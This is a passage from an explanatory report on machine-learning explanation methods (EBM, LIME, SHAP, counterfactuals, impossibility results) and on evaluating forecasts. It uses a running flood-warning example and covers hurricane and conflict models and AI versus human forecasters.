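where β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve for one input, and g converts the outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. A forecaster can plot the curve for the gauge and read off what tonight's water level contributes. The best-known modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) presents as part of a software package. Its training procedure improves one curve at a time by a very small amount, going round all the inputs repeatedly, so that their order does not matter. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as heavy rain on a high river.

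### Local approximation: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of any model by fitting a simple formula around it. For the flood forecast it would work as follows:

1. Create thousands of variations on tonight's readings.
2. Run the flood model on each of them.
3. Give each variation a weight, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from tonight's readings and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
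4. Fit a short linear formula to the results, with the closest variations counting most.

If f is the flood model, g the simple formula and z a variation, LIME minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is a penalty for using many inputs. The result might be that each extra 10 centimetres at the gauge adds 0.04 to the forecast. That figure depends on σ, which someone has to choose. If the forecast jumps once the river tops a wall, a small σ gives the slope on one side of the jump and a large σ mixes both sides. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful where a model bends sharply near the case. They suggest measuring how well it fits and showing that figure to the user.

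### Sharing out the forecast: SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, now among the most widely used methods of feature attribution. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's output. SHAP calculates these shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the forecast being explained and the model's average forecast.

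Suppose the flood model gives a risk score of 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with tonight's rainfall alone, 0.25 with the gauge alone and 0.70 with both. The amount each input adds depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders.

| Order | Rainfall adds | Gauge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, then gauge | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
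| Gauge, then rainfall | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.275 |

The shares add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70. For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

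Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive method with three properties: the inputs' shares add up to the model's output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from a sample of other cases, called the background, and averages the results. "Rainfall alone" means tonight's rain combined with gauge readings from other evenings. The usual version treats inputs as independent, so it will pair a cloudburst with a drought-level river, a combination that may never have occurred in the district. The choice of background also affects each input's share. If the office used only wet-season evenings, on which the model might average 0.40, tonight's score would be only 0.30 above the average, and the inputs would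 divide that smaller rise.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every set of inputs. There are four such sets for two inputs and more than a million for 20. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. General-purpose SHAP software uses a sample of the sets instead.

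### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about shares than about what would have led to a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who did not get a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for a changed case x′ that minimises

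λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two cases. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, the paper adds up the change in each input divided by how much that input typically varies, which tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

The choice of distance strongly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. With a plain distance, it suggested that two students would have had an average score if their earlier grade averages had been an impossible −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, it proposed plausible changes to their exam scores. It also changed the race of the two Black students in the sample to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race.

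Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed case, but this shows only how the model's output would change. The method uses no information about causes, so the resulting advice may be to earn more, without accounting for the fact that a better-paid job would also change the applicant's length of employment. A counterfactual could help the flood office even though residents cannot change the rain. For example, if the water level would have to be 1.5 metres lower for the forecast to drop below 0.20, a gauge error of a few centimetres would not affect the decision.

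### What the shares leave out

Suppose the duty official hears that the gauge may be stuck. Subtracting its share of 0.275 from 0.70 suggests a forecast of 0.425 without it, but the model gives 0.30. Rain and river together add 0.25 more than the sum of what each adds alone. SHAP splits this extra 0.25 equally between them, whereas removing the gauge removes all of it. If the threshold for evacuation were 0.40, an official who did the subtraction would order an evacuation even though the model's forecast without the gauge was below the threshold.

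The shares also don't measure cause. Rain raises the river, so part of the rain's effect on the town comes through the water level, and the way the model divides credit between rain and water level may not match how the river behaves. A blocked channel beside the gauge could raise the reading, and with it the gauge's share, without making a flood in the town any more likely.

The shares also don't show whether the forecast is reliable. A stuck gauge gets a share just as a working one does. The shares would still add up to 0.60 if only three in ten forecasts of 0.70 ended in a flood. The office can discover this only by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

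### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2019) concludes that agencies should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. The argument depends on three premises: post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful to the model, unfaithful explanations do harm, and interpretable models are about as accurate as opaque ones on structured data.

Rudin argues that any simpler explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin's example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated the tool with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race, except in so far as race is correlated with age and criminal history.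 An approximation can reproduce a tool's scores while using different inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful to the model, so they ask only that it match the model near the case in question. An official deciding about a flood tonight does not need to know how the model behaves in a drought. Rudin's premise also leaves room for statements that are partial but true. "Without the gauge, the forecast is 0.30" omits almost everything about the model but is exactly right. The premise is a strong objection to explaining a model through a simplified copy, but a much weaker one to reporting directly what the model does when someone changes an input.

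SHAP falls between the two, and recent work has made it look worse. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gathers examples from classification and regression in which SHAP scores mislead about which inputs matter. The definition of the scores is itself flawed, and the software's approximations add further error. The paper contends that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP.

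Rudin argues that this leads people to trust a bad model or blame it for the wrong fault, and leaves staff with two models to troubleshoot. Complicated tools also make clerical mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have about 130 entries each, will contain at least one error.

But a flawed explanation can also prevent harm. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online messages about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. Nobody would have suspected this from the accuracy figure. Rudin similarly concedes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed that a medical network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

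The developers in these cases could treat an explanation as a lead and check it, but a claimant whose refusal letter lists SHAP's top three inputs cannot. The harm premise is therefore more convincing for explanations that justify a decision than for those that help engineers find faults. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether explanations help the officials who work between developers and claimants.

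### Are interpretable models as accurate?

Rudin argues that a model need not sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could interpret the results, they could correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

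Several recent comparisons support the claim. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM averaged 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, two opaque methods that each combine many decision trees, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The EBM's lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. The reported averages imply that it trailed LightGBM by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones, which is still close to a tie.

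In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430, and the best opaque model reached 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A tuned EBM scored 1,292 and a tuned LightGBM 1,532. On the usual Elo scale, a 240-point gap means LightGBM would beat the EBM about 80% of the time. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, but LightGBM also had the advantage there. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM.

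Opaque models have improved since then. The newest are tabular foundation models, which learn from a vast number of artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without retraining. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a TabArena rating of 1,676 for its own model, which ranked only eleventh of 99 methods. Ratings from different dates are not strictly comparable because the competing methods change, but Rudin's premise is harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

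The favourable results also concern EBMs, which are the least simple of the interpretable models. An analyst can check any single score from an EBM with 40 inputs and a few dozen pair terms, but nobody could hold the whole calculation in mind as they could with three rules. In the 40-dataset comparison, two models designed to stay small scored 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC below the leading three, on a 100-point scale. The gap between simple and complex models can vary widely by dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), plain logistic regression scored 0.782 against XGBoost's 0.815 on one dataset, and 0.358 against 0.974 on another.

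An agency cannot look up in advance which case it is in. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for equations tended to perform best when the task was to predict a quantity. When the task was to choose between two classes, as in predicting whether someone will reoffend, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would perform best. Models built to be as compact as possible took much longer to train.

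Rudin proposes two policies. The stricter one would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder policy fits this mixed evidence better. If the flood office learned that an EBM missed one more flood in a hundred than the opaque model, it could decide whether to accept the extra misses in exchange for a model in which staff can spot a stuck gauge.

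An interpretable model can still be partly arbitrary, because many different points tables can fit the same prison records almost equally well, and two of them may classify the same prisoner differently. Showing a prisoner how the chosen table produced a score therefore does not explain why the prison chose that table. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines sets of such tables and requires that, in each one, adverse facts raise a prisoner's risk and progress in rehabilitation lowers it, as prison staff expect.

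### When explanations of the same score disagree

Researchers often cannot test an explanation's faithfulness directly, because nobody knows the true reasons for an opaque model's output. They can test whether different methods give the same account. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to a neural network trained on COMPAS data about 4,937 defendants. The data had only seven inputs. They compared the methods' rankings of those inputs and calculated, among other things,

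feature agreement = (number of inputs that both methods place in their top k) / k

For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was at least as bad for the neural network as for logistic regression, and worse still for a model that classified news text. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of an image mattered.

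Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate study, they showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The methods can disagree and still both be faithful, because they measure different things. Suppose the river is already so high that another 10 centimetres would not alter the forecast. LIME, with a small σ, would give the gauge almost no weight. SHAP would give it a large share, because tonight's reading is far from average. An official who saw either result under the heading "main reasons" would not know which of the two things had been measured.

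That defence fails if a single method gives conflicting explanations of the same case. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same case, changing only the random sample of 100 background cases. The model confidently gave one applicant an adverse credit rating. In the first run, the top three inputs were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run replaced all three with savings, checking account status and credit history.

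Hwang and colleagues found such differences across four datasets and several types of model, including when the model was highly confident. Better sampling did not remove them. Summarising the background into clusters made the runs agree more, but the results could be far from those based on all the training data. Earlier work they cite found that 1,000 background cases give steadier results than 100 but require more computation.

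They advise treating one run as a draw from a range of possible explanations. In their largest test, SHAP took about ten seconds per case, so an office could run it five times before sending a refusal letter. The office should also keep the background sample and the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices, in the audit record. Without them, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the reasons the claimant received.

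### The impossibility results

More computing power would make SHAP's results more stable, but it would not make them suitable for every question people use them to answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that some common inferences from SHAP can be no better than guessing.

Their results cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the background. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is commonly used with neural networks, meet both conditions.

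Suppose two flood models use only the river gauge. Both give 0.70 tonight and average 0.10 over past evenings, so by completeness the gauge's share is 0.60 in both. If the river keeps rising, one model's forecast will rise too, but the other's will fall, perhaps because the highest readings in its training data came from a broken sensor. An official who sees only the 0.60 cannot tell which model the office has.

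The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses the shares to decide whether a model's output falls as an input rises. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a falling output, and its specificity is the chance that it gives no false alarm when the output is rising. In the worst case over all the models allowed,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin does just as well, scoring 0.5 on both. The proof requires inputs that vary continuously, a background that includes cases some distance from the one being explained, and a type of model flexible enough to behave differently near the case and far from it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them the shares do reveal the direction.

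A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five with tabular data and three with images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

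These results show that a positive share is not evidence that raising the input would raise the output, although many people would read a bar chart of "reasons" that way. They don't show that SHAP calculates its shares incorrectly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes in any of ten inputs move the output by more than 1%. The method never raises a false alarm and finds over 90% of real effects, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. A points-based tool could complete that many runs in moments, but a large weather model could not. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

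### Findings since then

Later work has found limits even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input a separate share cannot represent some very simple functions if the inputs include even one correlated group. It also shows that attributions can succeed if they give a share to the group as a whole.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of a model's inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when those inputs are strongly correlated. For example, rainfall and river level rise together, so two flood models can be equally accurate while one relies mainly on rainfall and the other on river level. A ranking that stays the same for both models is unfaithful to one of them, while a faithful ranking changes whenever the office retrains its model and gets the other version. The office can avoid both problems only by leaving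 the order of the two inputs open, which makes the ranking incomplete.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that when different types of models make the same predictions, explanations can still attribute those predictions to different inputs. It proposes a score for how consistent an explanation is across such models. An agency could use this score to flag cases where the stated reasons depend on which model it bought.

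*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. Officials would then not see conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

The grouped approach is the most useful to an emergency manager when inputs are correlated. The flood office could report that rainfall and river level together raised the forecast by 0.60, without splitting the increase between them. If somebody doubts the gauge, staff can run the model without it and report the 0.30.

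## Testing a forecast and stating its uncertainty

Running the flood model without the gauge reading shows how much the forecast depends on it. Deciding whether to believe the 0.70 or the 0.30 requires a record of earlier forecasts and what happened after them.

### Reasons or a track record?

Google DeepMind's hurricane model did far better than the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's main physics-based model, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025. The GFS calculates the weather from known equations, so a meteorologist can trace a predicted turn to the winds that would cause it. DeepMind's model is opaque. It learned from historical records, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns that "a person could not extract on their own".

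The GFS repeatedly forecast that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea, which never happened, and its average five-day track error exceeded 500 miles, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. NOAA slides rank the DeepMind model first for the storm's track, level with or slightly ahead of the NHC's official forecast. An official who chose the model whose forecasts could be better explained would have chosen the GFS, which was less accurate for this storm.

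A track record is limited because it describes the average case. If the gauge is stuck tonight, a good score over ten years is weak evidence that tonight's forecast is accurate, because few of the scored forecasts used a stuck gauge. The official needs to know enough about tonight's inputs to tell whether the record applies.

A model's reasons can also make up for lower accuracy if they help people catch mistakes. Suppose that over 100 evenings an opaque model gives wrong advice 10 times and an interpretable one 15 times. If officials who read the interpretable model's reasons correct six of its errors and spoil none of its right answers, nine errors remain, which is one fewer than with the opaque model. If they correct only four, 11 remain, which is one more. The argument therefore depends on whether officials can spot errors reliably.

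Floods and hurricanes recur, and their outcomes are known within days, so officials should choose a model by its track record and use the facts of the current case to decide whether to trust its forecast. For a coup or a new kind of attack, the record may include no comparable case, so officials have to rely on reasons they can't easily check. A person refused a benefit is owed an explanation of their own case, however accurate the system is on average.

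### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A useful model needs both calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply, and it discriminates if it gives higher probabilities before floods than before dry evenings. If the district floods on 5% of evenings, a program that prints 0.05 every evening is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning before a flood.

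Skill is improvement over a simple baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the NHC's review of its 2025 season, calculate it as

skill = 100 × (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error

The National Hurricane Center compares its storm track forecasts with a baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. Its two-day Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 72%, which means their average error was 28% of the baseline's.

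The Brier score measures probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower is better. For forecasts of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 with outcomes yes, no and no:

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
(0.2 − 0)² = 0.04
(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
Brier score = 0.94 / 3 ≈ 0.31

Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than these forecasts did. Nearly all of the error comes from the confident forecast that turned out wrong. But three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster by.

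A reliability diagram shows where a model is miscalibrated. The office sorts its old forecasts into groups by stated probability, finds how often a flood followed in each group, and plots the second number against the first. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose ten years of forecasts give these results:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Floods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
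| 0.10 | 200 | 18 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 21 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |

The last point falls below the diagonal, which suggests that the model's 0.70 forecasts are too high. But even with a perfectly calibrated model, 11 or fewer floods would follow 20 such forecasts about one time in nine, so the office can't be sure that the forecasts are too high.

The Brier score for the whole table is 0.139. Always stating the overall flood rate of 0.21 would score 0.166, so the model's skill is about 16%. Miscalibration adds only 0.002 to its score. Most of the remaining error comes from the model giving similar probabilities to evenings that flooded and evenings that did not. Adjusting the probabilities will not reduce that error, so the office would need better data or a better model.

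National Hurricane Center forecasters publish probabilities of this kind for whether a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though storms formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated chance was 70% to 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low in the 10% to 30% range.

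### Ensembles and prediction intervals

The share of an ensemble's runs in which the town floods is a reliable probability only if the runs differ enough. If all 31 runs start from the same wrong river level, they can produce similar forecasts that are all wrong.

The office can check the ensemble's spread against past events. The 31 runs divide the possible river levels into 32 ranges, including one below all the runs and one above them. In a sound ensemble, the real level is equally likely to fall in any of these ranges, so it should be higher or lower than every run in about 2 cases out of 32, or 6%. If this happens in 20% of cases, the ensemble is too narrow and its probabilities are too extreme.

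A prediction interval gives a range for a quantity and how often such ranges should contain the true value. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, publishes high and low scenarios with its conflict forecasts. Its *CAST methodology* describes a variant of conformal prediction, which sets the width of the range from the model's past errors. The developers have the model forecast past periods in order, as if each were still in the future, and measure its errors. At a setting of 0.05, they expect 95% of later event counts to fall inside the range.

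A forecaster could reach any coverage by giving very wide ranges, so a fair score has to penalise width as well as misses. For a 90% interval, the interval score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is again better. If the forecast is a peak of 2.0 to 3.0 metres and the river reaches 3.2, the score is 1.0 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.0. A wider forecast of 1.5 to 3.5 metres would have scored 2.0.

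### From a forecast to a recommendation

The probability threshold for evacuating is the cost of evacuation divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster happened. If evacuating the town costs 8 million and would prevent a loss of 20 million, the threshold is 8/20 = 0.40. At a forecast probability of 0.70, evacuation prevents an expected loss of 14 million at a cost of 8 million, an expected net gain of 6 million.

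The official only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below the threshold, so the 0.70 doesn't have to be exact. Errors in the costs can also move the threshold.

| What turns out to be wrong | Probability against threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance is 0.90 | 0.90 against 0.40 | Evacuate |
| Forecasts of 0.70 come true 55% of the time | 0.55 against 0.40 | Evacuate |
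| The gauge is stuck, and the model gives 0.30 without it | 0.30 against 0.40 | Stay |
| Evacuation costs 12 million | 0.70 against 0.60 | Evacuate |
| Evacuation costs 15 million | 0.70 against 0.75 | Stay |
| A late start means that evacuation prevents only 10 million of the loss | 0.70 against 0.80 | Stay |

A stuck gauge or a delay of a few hours would therefore change the order, but the possible overconfidence in the reliability table would not. An analyst with ten minutes should use them to check the gauge and the roads.

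Errors that barely cross the threshold also cost little. If the true chance is 0.35, evacuating wastes an average of 8 − 7 = 1 million, compared with 7 million if the true chance is 0.05.

The rule treats a loss of 20 million as twice as bad as a loss of 10 million, which may not hold for a town that one flood could ruin. It also requires someone to put a value on deaths, and it allows only two choices. If a better forecast will arrive in six hours and there will still be time to evacuate the town, waiting may be better than either.

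### AI models in two hurricane seasons

The NHC first used AI models in live operations in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the DeepMind model with the official forecasts and other models on identical sets of forecasts, so that no model scored better because it had no forecasts for the hard storms. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, they were better than the official forecasts and every combination of models from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparison excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms because the model was not yet available.

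The results for intensity were closer. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about as accurate as DeepMind at other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind was the best single model up to 48 hours, but specialised hurricane models were more accurate at longer lead times.

The DeepMind model kept its lead in track forecasts in 2026. By early September, it was ahead of the official forecasts and all other publicly available guidance across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). For intensity, it had only kept pace with the official forecast. A weighted combination of models was doing best, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which draws on the same analysis.

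In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. One storm is weak evidence, but this one fits two seasons of results for DeepMind's model. Those results cover only that model, and Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns against assuming that its AI competitors are as good.

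Human forecasters kept an advantage in rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues measured this with the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If ten storms intensify rapidly and a forecaster predicts eight cases, four of them correctly, the index is 4 hits / (4 hits + 6 misses + 4 false alarms) = 0.29. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models available to forecasters in real time. Most of that period came before the DeepMind model entered service, so this comparison is weak evidence of what the newest AI can do.

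### Forecasting armed conflict

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Without a baseline, these figures are weak evidence of skill. Because wars tend to last, repeating the previous year's list would probably have got many of the same countries right.

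For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half of the 59,600 already recorded for 2025 when PRIO published the forecast. The forecast accounts for the possibility that the war will end. Averaging the death tolls expected under heavy fighting and under a ceasefire can give a number that is far from both. This is why the VIEWS team ran a public challenge for forecasts that assign a probability to every possible death toll. PRIO illustrates the benefit to policymakers with the example of a month in which the average forecast is 10 deaths but there is a small chance of 1,000.

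Researchers from 13 institutions submitted forecasts in advance for July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, VIEWS's simple benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of all of these forecasts at both country and local level. Conflictology uses the death counts from the previous 12 months as the range of possible outcomes for each coming month.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the models that ranked first among the contributions at the local level, though that ranking may have left out the benchmarks. The models cover 13,110 grid squares in Africa and the Middle East. The paper's main measure, which extends the Brier score to quantities, scores the forecast on whether deaths will be at most 0, at most 1, at most 2 and so on, then adds up the results. In backtests for 2018 to 2023, the main model scored between 1% and 12% better than a forecast of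 zero deaths everywhere.

That small margin may still matter. Fewer than 0.4% of the monthly observations include any deaths, so a forecast of zero is nearly always right. Simulations by Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that small differences in score reflect sizeable differences in quality. The models predict where violence will happen better than when. In one square in Cameroon, over 99% of the simulated outcomes were zero, but significant violence followed. An aid agency choosing where to keep supplies can use such forecasts more safely than an embassy deciding which week to leave.

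### Language models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from prediction markets or are generated from databases of economic figures, conflict events and similar data. According to Epoch AI, its scale is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

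In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The gap between its accuracy and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least that large would be common if the two were equally accurate. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

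Superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would compare on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, emphasizes this gap. Its *Not So Fast* also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need only a climate database. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still outperformed the best AI on market questions in spring 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 (lower is better).

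Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner test in which human professionals and AI bots answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and Metaculus had 10 professionals answer 99 of them. It combined the ten best bots into a team and scored the team against the professionals, with zero meaning equal performance. The team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03.

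Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap shrank to −0.26 in the summer season, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency can't get expert accuracy by averaging whatever models it has.

These results make it hard to maintain that language models are worse than expert forecasters at public questions that resolve within months. A ministry's questions may be harder. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI systems see the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that mostly repeats the market price will look expert on these questions, but not on questions that have no market, such as those based on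 secret intelligence.

### How tests mislead

In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened. This gives results in hours instead of months, but they are invalid if information about the outcome reaches the model. A language model may have read about the event in training, and a search tool can return a misdated page that reveals the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a paper in which an AI system had an error score of 0.108 on two finished ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The paper reports leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a leaked answer cut a question's error from 0.111 to zero, leaks on fewer than 3% of the questions could explain the whole lead.

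Models that learn from tables have the same problem. If the flood office splits its records at random, Monday's readings may go into the training set and Tuesday's, from the same flood, into the test set. Mittermaier and colleagues kept their data in chronological order. To forecast December 2018 from data that ended in October 2017, they trained only on cases up to August 2016. Each case's outcome came 14 months later, so the outcomes of more recent cases would not yet have been known. The office should also test with the gauge readings as they stood on the night, without later corrections.

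When an event is rare, a forecast that never predicts it can still score well. If violence occurs in 0.4% of cases, a constant forecast of zero has a Brier score of 0.004, and an interval from zero to zero contains the true value 99.6% of the time. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) found that two conflict models clearly beat a forecast of no change on most measures, but the no-change forecast stayed competitive on the Brier score. Measures that ignore correct predictions of no violence, such as the critical success index, are more informative here.

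The more systems a buyer tests, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. If 20 suppliers offer models exactly as good as the present one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better in a trial, the chance that at least one does is 64%. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a respondent raises this objection to ForecastBench, which tests several systems every two weeks. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table, but by April only one did. A buyer could guard against false winners by running a second trial on new cases.

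Conditions can also change after a test. One benchmark in the conflict backtests assumed that the latest death counts, from October 2022, would continue. That fighting largely stopped, and the benchmark's average error for 2023 was 9.75 deaths per square each month, when the actual average was only 0.22 deaths. A new flood wall could similarly make the district's model inaccurate, and tests on older floods would not reveal the problem.

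Finally, a warning can change the outcome. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 0.70 chance of flooding on 100 evenings, and each time the office puts up temporary barriers that stop half of the floods. Only 35 floods follow, so the model looks badly overconfident on the reliability diagram. If the office retrains it on those results, its forecast for the same conditions will drop to 0.35. That is below the 0.40 threshold for putting up barriers, so the office will leave them in storage, and 70 floods will follow over 100 such evenings.

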